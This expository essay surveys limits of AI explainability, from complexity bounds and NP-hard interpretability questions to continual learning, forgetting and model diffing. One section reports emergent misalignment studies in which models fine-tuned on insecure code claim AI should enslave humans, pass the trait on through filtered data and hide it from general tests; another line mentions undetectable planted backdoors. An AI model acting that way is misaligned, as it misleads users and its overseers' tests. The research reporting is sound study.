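In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to prove the Complexity Gap Theorem, which states that an explanation significantly less complex than a network must give a different output from the network for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's shortest program would also compute the network's outputs. The network would then be no more complex than its explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

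This nearly restates the definition. The theorem does not rule out an explanation that is wrong about one input in a trillion, which would satisfy most people. A network's complexity can also be far smaller than the file that stores its weights. For example, one sentence completely explains the symmetry detector from 1986: it turns on if the row reads the same in both directions.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. One can explain such a function approximately by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and listing one output per box. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and 100 inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. This shows only that one method of explaining is impractical for large networks. Rao also states a lower bound for every smooth function and every method, which cannot be right, because a function that always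 outputs 5 is smooth and the short explanation "always 5" is exact.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

A more informative result relates the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, measure performance by log-perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the right output was under the model, in bits. Log-perplexity is 3 if the model gave the right output a probability of 1/8, and 0 if it gave it a probability of 1.

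They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for any output, as precisely as anyone likes. The weights themselves pass this test, given the code that runs them. For any model and any such explanation, Suzuki and Wang prove that

average log-perplexity + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output given the input,

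apart from some small terms. "Given the input" means that the shortest program may use the input for free. The small terms are about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length and a constant that is the same for every model. The explanation here only has to cover the model's behaviour on one input. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long, again up to a constant.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. From the explanation, a computer can calculate the probability of every output, then divide a line of length 1 into segments, one for each output and as long as that output's probability. Any point inside a segment identifies its output. Each extra bit used to specify the point halves the stretch of line where it could lie, so an output with probability 1/8 needs about 3 bits, which is its log-perplexity. The explanation and these bits together form a program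 that prints the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

So if the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all occur together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete faithfulness. A complex environment is usually unavoidable, and nobody wants to sacrifice good performance or an understandable explanation, so they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

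### How much length the inequality requires

For some tasks the inequality requires no explanation. If the right output is the result of 100 coin tosses, its complexity is about 100 bits, but even the best possible model has a log-perplexity of 100 bits, so the two cancel. The inequality requires an explanation only when the outputs are complex and the model can still predict them.

Even then, the length required for a single input is modest. Suppose the right reply to a question has 1,000 characters, about half a page of text, which take up 7,000 bits at 7 bits each. A program that contains the reply and prints it is barely longer, so the reply's complexity cannot be much more than 7,000 bits. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the reply, even for a model that is certain of every word. A complete explanation of the model's behaviour on that question may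 have to be much longer, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

Treating many questions as one long question makes the bound much stronger, because a single explanation of the whole model must then account for all the answers. For example, a model could be trained to output the phone numbers of a million people, where each number is seven random digits. Each number contains about 23 bits, so the million answers have a complexity of about 23 million bits. If the model assigns probability 1 to every correct answer, its log-perplexity is 0. Any complete explanation of the model must then contain at least 23 million bits, or 3.3 million characters. At the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute, this would take about 50 hours to read.

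In effect, the inequality measures how much a model has memorised that nobody could have worked out from the question. Large language models have memorised an enormous number of facts, so a complete explanation of such a model has to be long enough to contain them. The theorem does not establish whether the way the model uses those facts is also complicated.

Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation can't be understood, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be regular, like "01" repeated a million times, and rightly reply that it would then have a short version. But a telephone directory is long and irregular and has no short version, and people used directories for a century without difficulty because they looked up one name at a time. A directory is a catalog, readable in the way that MYCIN's rules were, and Matthias said that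 networks have no such catalog.

Their assumption is more plausible for the weights. They estimate that a person reading day and night could get through about 4 billion bits of text a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each has 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read. Looking up individual weights wouldn't help, because no single weight would answer a question by itself.

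The inequality also ignores running time. In chess, the best move follows from the rules, and a short program could find it by trying every possible continuation. The best move therefore has low complexity given the position, and the inequality sets a minimum length close to zero for an explanation of a network that plays perfectly. The short program would count as a completely faithful explanation of that network, although it would take far too long to run. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they leave out running time, which other results take into account.

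### A readable network with a hard question

Suppose a museum's corridors meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. Checking whether a proposed placement of guards covers the whole museum is easy. Finding a placement with the fewest guards seems to be much harder, and computer scientists widely believe that no method is fast for every museum. "Fast" here means that the time grows like a fixed power of the museum's size, such as its square, rather than doubling with each extra junction.

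This puzzle is known as vertex cover. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is NP-complete, which means that a proposed placement can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every other problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as all of these quickly checkable problems.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used the guard puzzle to show that a common kind of explanation, the smallest change to an input that would change the decision, is NP-hard to find. In their example, a journal uses AI to accept or reject papers, and a rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted.

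A simplified version of their proof uses a museum with three junctions, A, B and C, and a corridor between each pair. The corresponding network has one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a guard and 0 if not, and one hidden neuron per corridor. The neuron for corridor AB computes ReLU(1 − A − B), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons' values and outputs "safe" if the total is 0.

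| Guards at | Neuron AB | Neuron BC | Neuron AC | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unsafe |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safe |

With no guards, the network outputs "unsafe". The smallest change that reverses this decision is to add two guards, which is also the solution to the puzzle. A network like this can be built for any museum, so a fast method for finding the smallest change in any network would quickly solve the guard puzzle for every museum, and all the other problems too.

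This network is easy to read, because every hidden neuron has an exact meaning, such as "corridor AB is unguarded", and every weight has an obvious purpose. Yet someone could know all of this about a network for a huge museum and still have no quick way to answer a simple question about the network. So this obstacle remains even if Cammarata is right that neurons are clean.

Barceló and colleagues compared several such questions across three kinds of model. These included decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and single neurons, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold.

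| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Do these facts settle it, whatever the other inputs are? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a yes? | Fast | Hard to count exactly, but fast to approximate | Hard even to approximate |

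Some of these questions are easy for a single neuron because each input affects the sum separately. Suppose the neuron's weights are 3, −5 and −2, its inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and it outputs yes if the sum is at least 0. The sum is 1. Changing the first input would lower it by 3, changing the second would lower it by 5, and changing the third would raise it by 2. To turn the output to no with as few changes as possible, one can start with the change that lowers the sum most, which is enough by itself here. In a network, two changes together can have an effect that neither has alone, as with the two guards, so ranking the changes one by one no longer works.

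These results mostly fit the common view that networks are harder to understand than simpler models. But finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable. Barceló and colleagues say that their measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability, and it is probably better seen as a measure of how much computation it takes to answer certain questions.

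### Guarantees and small circuits

Proving guarantees about a network presents the same problem. In the grade network, three weights were enough to prove an upper limit on every student's score. For a larger network, people use a program called a verifier, which searches for an input that meets a given condition and produces a forbidden output. The search needs only simple arithmetic once it is fixed which ReLU neurons output 0, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

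The search for circuits rests on the idea that networks might produce their abilities through small circuits, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call the circuit hypothesis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Even if a small circuit exists, it may not be possible to find it in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search are intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour.

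The museum example illustrates why. Suppose we add a hidden neuron that is positive whenever there are more than five guards, so that the network outputs "safe" only if five or fewer guards cover every corridor. If no such placement exists, the output is always "unsafe". We can then freeze every hidden neuron at its value for an empty museum and still get the right output, so the smallest circuit needs no hidden neurons. If such a placement does exist, the frozen network wrongly outputs "unsafe" for it, so the circuit needs at least one hidden neuron. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit could therefore quickly find out whether five guards are enough.

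Finding a circuit takes much less computation if it doesn't have to be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues define a weaker target, a circuit that works and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. For a network with a million parts, a search that halves the possibilities at each step can find such a circuit in about 20 checks. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts, and each check may itself take a lot of computation.

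### Circuits with a proof attached

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits that provably match the full network on images near chosen examples. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, with fixed values for everything outside it, as Gao and colleagues did. Hadad and colleagues instead used the verifier to check whether the circuit and the full network, given the same input, could ever differ in output by more than a set tolerance. The check covered every image in a small neighbourhood around each chosen image, which includes infinitely many slight changes to its pixels. They started with the full network, removed one part at a time, and kept each removal only if the verifier could prove that the circuit still matched to within the tolerance.

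They compared these circuits with ones found by testing sample inputs, on four networks that process images:

| Images | Average parts in the proven circuit | Average time to find it | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 30 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
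| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 7 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

The proven circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood by construction, and were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood, often after tiny changes to the image. Other circuits may fail in the same way, including those in language models, where researchers have mostly relied on samples.

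However, the networks are small ones from the benchmarks that researchers use to compare verifiers. A part is one neuron in the digit network and one filter (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image) in the others. Even in a further test that varied the values outside the circuit, the largest circuits averaged about 66 filters, whereas Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons of one kind alone. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models but expect verifiers to keep improving. The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods the researchers chose, so they don't show how the network treats a very different image.

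A proven circuit is also not necessarily the smallest. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six parts and two inputs, in which the output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. One part copies the second input, and two others both copy the first. These three make a working circuit because the two copies of the first input cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of the first input leaves a single part that reproduces the output by itself. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop at three parts. Two other parts of the network also reproduce the output together, so a network can have more than one correct circuit.

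### What the worst case leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It is commonly believed to mean that no method is fast for every network. Engineers only need to explain the networks that training produces, and those may be easier. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Experience with other NP-hard problems also gives some grounds for optimism. To look for the smallest circuits, Hadad and colleagues had to solve another NP-hard problem, finding the smallest collection that includes at least one member of each of many groups. Modern solvers often handle this problem well, and in some runs the researchers could use them to confirm that a circuit was as small as possible.

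If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a person who trains a network can plant a flaw in it that no efficient test will detect.

The bound on length does not apply to partial explanations. Gao and colleagues' account of how a model closes its brackets is short because it leaves out everything else the model does, and it still predicted a mistake. But leaving things out doesn't always make an explanation easier to check. "This model never helps anyone build a weapon" is a short statement about a small part of a model's behaviour, but it covers every possible input. Proving it would require a verifier that works on models far beyond the reach of current verifiers. Matthias thought this kind of knowledge mattered most, and the difficulty of checking it, more than its length, keeps it out of reach.

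None of these theorems settles whether large networks have explanations that a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On this view, an explanation is a claim about what causes the network's outputs, so experiments can show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The symmetry detector and the bracket circuit are good examples for their side, but both are small.

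Hendrycks and Hiscott take the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into something short enough for a person to grasp. They compare models to other complex systems, which scientists often understand better by studying large-scale patterns than by tracing every component, and would prefer that AI researchers do the same. The phone numbers support part of their argument, since no method can shorten a million unrelated facts. But the example doesn't show that the procedures a model applies to its facts are equally hard to compress.

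According to Cammarata's audit, Qwen3-32B has about 3.2 million poles. If each took 20 words to describe, the list would have 64 million words and take about six months to read without a break. Reading the model's 32 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take more than a century. The list would still be far from complete. It would be more useful as a directory than as something to read from start to finish, provided that the entries were accurate and someone knew which ones to look up.

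## What changes when the network keeps learning

A directory of Qwen3-32B's neurons would describe only one setting of the model's weights, and the same is true of any circuit, proof or test score. Any of them can go out of date if training continues. How much goes out of date depends on how far the effects of the new training spread.

### How one lesson affects another

A simple spam filter might have one weight per word and score a message by adding up the weights of its words. When a user marks "cheap flights" as spam, a training step raises the weights of "cheap" and "flights" by 0.1 each, so the message's score rises by 0.2. The score of "piano lessons" stays the same because it shares no words with that message. "Cheap lessons" shares one word, so its score rises by 0.1, even though the user expressed no opinion about lessons.

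The same reasoning works for any network. Call the input it is learning from A, and any other input B. For each weight, let g(A) be the rate at which the output for A rises as that weight rises, and let g(B) be the same rate for B. (These are gradients of the output, whereas the gradients in the grade example were those of the error.) A training step meant to raise the output for A moves each weight by s × g(A), where s is a small number that depends on the learning rate and on how wrong the output was. That movement changes the output for B by s × g(A) × g(B). Adding this up over all the weights gives

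change in output for B ≈ s × [sum of g(A) × g(B) over all weights].

The sum in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients. In the spam filter, g is 1 for words in the message and 0 for all others, so the dot product is the number of shared words, which is 0 for "piano lessons" and 1 for "cheap lessons". In larger networks the dot product can also be negative, and then raising the output for A lowers it for B. The formula is approximate because the gradients change as the weights change, but it works well for small steps.

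The formula also explains why, in the grade network, one training step on a student with inputs 1, 0 and 1 reversed the prediction for a student with inputs 0, 1 and 0, although the two differ on every input. The dot product of their gradients, taken for the final sum before the squeezing function, is 1.475, and s is 0.9 × 0.131, or 0.118. The formula predicts that the second student's sum will rise by 0.174, which matches the actual rise to three decimal places. The output bias accounts for 1 of the 1.475, the two connections into the output neuron for 0.47, and everything in earlier layers for less than 0.01. Training on one of these students therefore affects the prediction for the other almost entirely through the last layer, which is used for every student.

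This spreading also makes training useful. When training on A improves the output for B, the effect is called generalisation, and a network without it could only repeat its training examples. The same spreading causes errors when it makes the output for B worse.

### Forgetting

A training step on one example can worsen a network's output on another. Ordinary training mixes the examples, so the network soon sees the other example again and the damage is corrected. When the old examples stop coming, nothing corrects the damage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the result in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then to add 2, and it quickly lost the first set of sums. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting.

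Learning new tasks can still make a network forget old ones. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), a real robot learned to make one kind of sandwich after another. Each took four steps: grasp the ingredient, put it on the bread, grasp the top slice and cover the sandwich. Just after learning to make a steak sandwich, the robot completed all four. After one more task it left out the steak, after three it released the bread off the plate, and after four it completed none of the steps. Replay, which mixes stored or regenerated examples of old tasks into the new training, largely prevented this, although the robot became less precise and sometimes dropped a fried egg.

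Examining only the finished model can hide forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the traces that individual documents left in OLMo 2, an open language model. At the end of training, documents from early in the run were about as detectable as documents from much later. Tracking the traces over time showed that early documents kept only 21% of their peak effect, while late ones kept 82%. The late documents had a weaker effect to begin with because the learning rate was lower by then, and this offset the difference in forgetting.

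The choice of comparison also matters when a network is updated. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated planners for self-driving cars on real driving logs, one type of traffic situation at a time. A common measure of forgetting compares the final performance on a task with the performance just after learning it. One updated planner drove worse in simulation than the version it was meant to replace, but this measure detected no change over 12 runs because the loss had occurred before the first reading.

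### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps learning can also get worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this separately from forgetting. They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, tested them on new pictures of the same two kinds, then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that could still learn properly should have done as well on the 2,000th task as on the first few. Standard networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden neurons, and sometimes worse.

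In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot was failing every attempt. Most of the neurons in its network had become dormant. Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights often helped. Their own method, continual backpropagation, also resets a tiny share of the least-used neurons to random values at each step, and it kept networks learning in both experiments. An entry in a directory of neurons would become wrong as soon as its neuron was reset, though the method resets only the neurons the network uses least.

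Larger networks hold out for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each round they took a copy of the model and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese, then threw the copy away. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the table that represents words), eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

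0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269,

so a model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long.

They conclude that scale alone can't prevent the decline. Scale may still delay the decline beyond any training run that anyone would want to do. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula puts the decline at about 540 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates very far, from models less than a three-thousandth of that size. The decline they measured was small, at most a few per cent for the larger models, and much less severe than that of the robot that could no longer walk.

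In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) attribute much of the problem to sudden changes. When they blended each task gradually into the next, networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. Matthias's conference would be a hard case, because floor 34 becomes busy overnight. But sudden changes can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw a similar decline in three of their smaller models when they mixed all eight languages from the start.

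### Narrow training that changes conduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a much stranger kind of spreading, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to assert that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

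Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not develop in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So the insecure code is not enough by itself, and the researchers suspect the effect depends on the intention the code implies.

The interference formula suggests that the training examples and the unrelated questions must share something inside the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations and reports that removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from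 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned. This is strong evidence that the bad behaviour spreads through something the model already had. Oddly, removing the directions from the weight updates instead had no effect, so deleting that part of each training step is not enough to block interference.

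Filtering the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model fine-tuned on insecure code produced lists of numbers, and the researchers threw out every list that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as bad as possible. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes need some caution, because Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score, and the fine-tuning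 method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture.

Their results show that a short questionnaire can miss harmful changes in an updated model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made popular, but the measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that two common repairs, diluting the bad data and training on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training.

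Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. These findings weaken the case for any simple law of emergent misalignment, but they don't make an updated model's behaviour any easier to predict.

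### Which features survive

Checking an updated model would take less work if its internal features stayed the same. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven points in training and matched features that fired on the same text. In the smaller model, they divided the features present after the first 1% of training into four groups by how broadly they fired. Of the broadest group, 43% survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest.

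Around 50 long-lived features in each model were especially important. Their triggers were largely settled early in training, but their effects on the model's predictions kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues restored these features' early effects and changed nothing else, the predictions got worse by about as much as when they removed the features altogether. A directory entry could therefore be wrong about what a feature does even if it is still right about what activates it. However, these survival rates are probably too pessimistic for light fine-tuning, because training from scratch changes a model far more than a typical update does.

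They also include errors made by the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. Someone who used this method to compare a model before and after an update could conclude that 70% of its features had changed even if the update had changed nothing. The practical error may be smaller, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information and that the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns.

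Model diffing is meant to avoid the problem by studying both versions together. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares two designs. A crosscoder joins the activations of the old and new models into one list and learns a single set of features that reconstructs all of it. The other design subtracts the old activations from the new ones and learns features of the difference.

A crosscoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still miss what an update changed. Suppose that two neurons have activations of 2.0 and 1.0 before an update, and 2.1 and 1.6 after it. A crosscoder that reconstructed both versions as 2.05 and 1.3 would have a squared error of 0.185 out of a total of 11.97, so it would look 98.5% accurate while missing the change entirely. If the activations are subtracted first, the data are the differences, 0.1 and 0.6, and a model that ignored the change would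 explain nothing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports this kind of weakness in practice, finding that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

These methods have no standard error rate. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes model diffing as a new field without mature tools, and later work has added new designs faster than agreed ways to score them. For now, model diffing is better at suggesting what to test after an update than at showing that nothing else changed.

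### Frozen models with notebooks

The leading language models mostly avoid these problems because they don't learn while in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's weights are frozen once it is released. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up information in a separate database. It can also use anything in its context window, the text it can process at one time. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users and learn nothing from it.

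An explanation of a frozen model's weights stays valid until the next release, but not every test result does. Notes and earlier conversations are part of the input, so a model that behaved well when tested without notes may behave differently once it has many, even though its weights are the same, because the tests didn't cover that input. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of workplace tests for AI agents, therefore counts changes to stored information, as well as changes to weights, as learning.

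People in the field disagree about how long this arrangement will last. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026. Patel doubts that an ever-growing record of experience can replace changes to the weights, partly because compressing experience helps people to generalise from it. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks no special method is needed, because further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Some of the hesitation is about safety. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", because users expect what worked yesterday to work today.

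Factories can't always wait for a new model release. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, with a new one about every ten weeks on average. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production, and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods, combined with a planning method that allows for uncertainty, cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

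This is a milder form of continual learning than Matthias had in mind. His elevator changes its behaviour while people are riding in it, whereas a model that learns a new configuration every few weeks can be frozen and tested between updates, and somebody could approve each planned update. The Bosch results are good evidence that continual learning can be worthwhile in a factory, but they concern prediction, and a wrong prediction about a machine is easier to notice than a change in a chatbot's behaviour.

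### Adding a part that learns quickly

Most remedies for forgetting are meant to control interference within one set of weights. Replay retrains the network on old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, slows changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. Gradient projection alters each training step so that it leaves old outputs unchanged.

In the spam filter, suppose that "cheap lessons" turns out to be a legitimate message. An ordinary step lowers "cheap" and "lessons" by 0.1 each, which also lowers the score of "cheap flights" by 0.1. Projection instead lowers "cheap" by 0.05, raises "flights" by 0.05 and lowers "lessons" by 0.1. The score of "cheap flights" doesn't change, and "cheap lessons" falls by 0.15 instead of 0.2. The filter therefore learns slightly more slowly, and each additional message it has to protect slows it further. If these three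 weights had to preserve the scores of three sufficiently different messages, they couldn't change at all. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes a related method that keeps a compressed memory of the main patterns in each task's inputs, uses it to adjust later training steps, and removes it when training is over.

A more drastic approach is to freeze the old weights and put new knowledge somewhere else. The inspiration often comes from the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module updates its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the large core model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning divides a network into parts that change at different speeds, with the deepest layers mostly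 fixed. Goodhart thinks this reduces interference but doesn't solve forgetting.

The most widely used version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. LoRA keeps these weights fixed and adds a correction to each, computed from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers. In the simplest case, each neuron on either side gets one number, and the correction to a weight is the product of the numbers for the two neurons it connects. This takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Adding up 32 such corrections takes 64,000 numbers and allows more complicated changes. Because the original weights are unchanged, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, which replay and projection don't guarantee.

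But a frozen model's good behaviour doesn't carry over when an adapter is added. All 104 fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues tested were frozen models with LoRA adapters, including the Ministral models with the largest changes. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of the simplest kind. The old test results are valid again if the adapter is removed, but if it stays, the model and adapter need to be tested together as a new system.

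## Why a learner has to make errors

Testing a model together with its adapter measures how often the combination goes wrong but doesn't reduce its errors. Matthias's second claim is that no engineer can remove all the errors from a machine that learns by trial and error. He described such a mistake as "just the exploration of the solution space by the machine itself". This description fits a controller that tries an option to find out how good it is, but not his lung cancer network. Errors made to learn and errors left after learning have different causes, so they need separate treatment.

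### The price of finding out

Suppose an elevator controller can leave idle cars in the lobby or spread them over the building. The share of passengers who get a car within 30 seconds is 50% when the cars wait in the lobby and 60% when they are spread out. The controller isn't given these rates, and each passenger's wait provides data only on the arrangement just used. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

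The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. Here, each passenger served from the lobby reduces the expected number of successes by 0.1, so the regret is 0.1 times the number of such passengers.

A controller that always spreads the cars out has no regret in this building. In a building where the rates are the other way round, it would lose 100,000 successes in a million trials. In 1985 Lai and Robbins therefore considered only learners that do well whatever the rates are, meaning that their regret always grows more slowly than any power of the number of trials. For every such learner, they proved that in the long run

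regret ≥ ln(number of trials) × [sum of gap ÷ divergence over all the worse options].

The gap is the difference in success rate between an option and the best one. *Lean From Thy Neighbor* (2017) gives the divergence for rewards that are simply success or failure. If the worse option succeeds at rate p and the best at rate q, it is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6 this comes to 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so over a million trials the learner uses the lobby about 13.8 ÷ 0.0204 times, or roughly 680, and loses about 68 successes. These estimates use only the leading term of the bound, which describes the limit as the number of trials grows, so the exact numbers for a million trials could differ somewhat.

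The divergence measures how much evidence one trial provides. Suppose there is a second building where the lobby succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and is the better choice. Giving up on the lobby is right in the first building, but in the second it means choosing wrongly for the rest of the million trials. The learner should therefore give up only when the chance of being wrong is about one in a million. Each trial of the lobby in the first building makes the second building about 2% less likely relative to the first, so it takes about 680 trials to reach odds of a million to one in favour of the first building. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, mentions only one technique for proving lower bounds on regret, which is to compare situations that are hard to tell apart.

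Lai and Robbins also found a method that reaches their bound in the long run, and *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) analyses a later method that reaches it for a wider range of rewards. A good learner's errors become rarer but never stop. It uses the lobby about 680 times over a million trials and about 1,015 times over a billion.

Nearly equal options take longer to tell apart. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives about 69,000 uses of the worse option in a million trials and a loss of 690 successes. If the gap is 0.001, a million trials are barely enough to detect it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives a separate lower bound on the loss in such worst cases, which grows with the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of trials.

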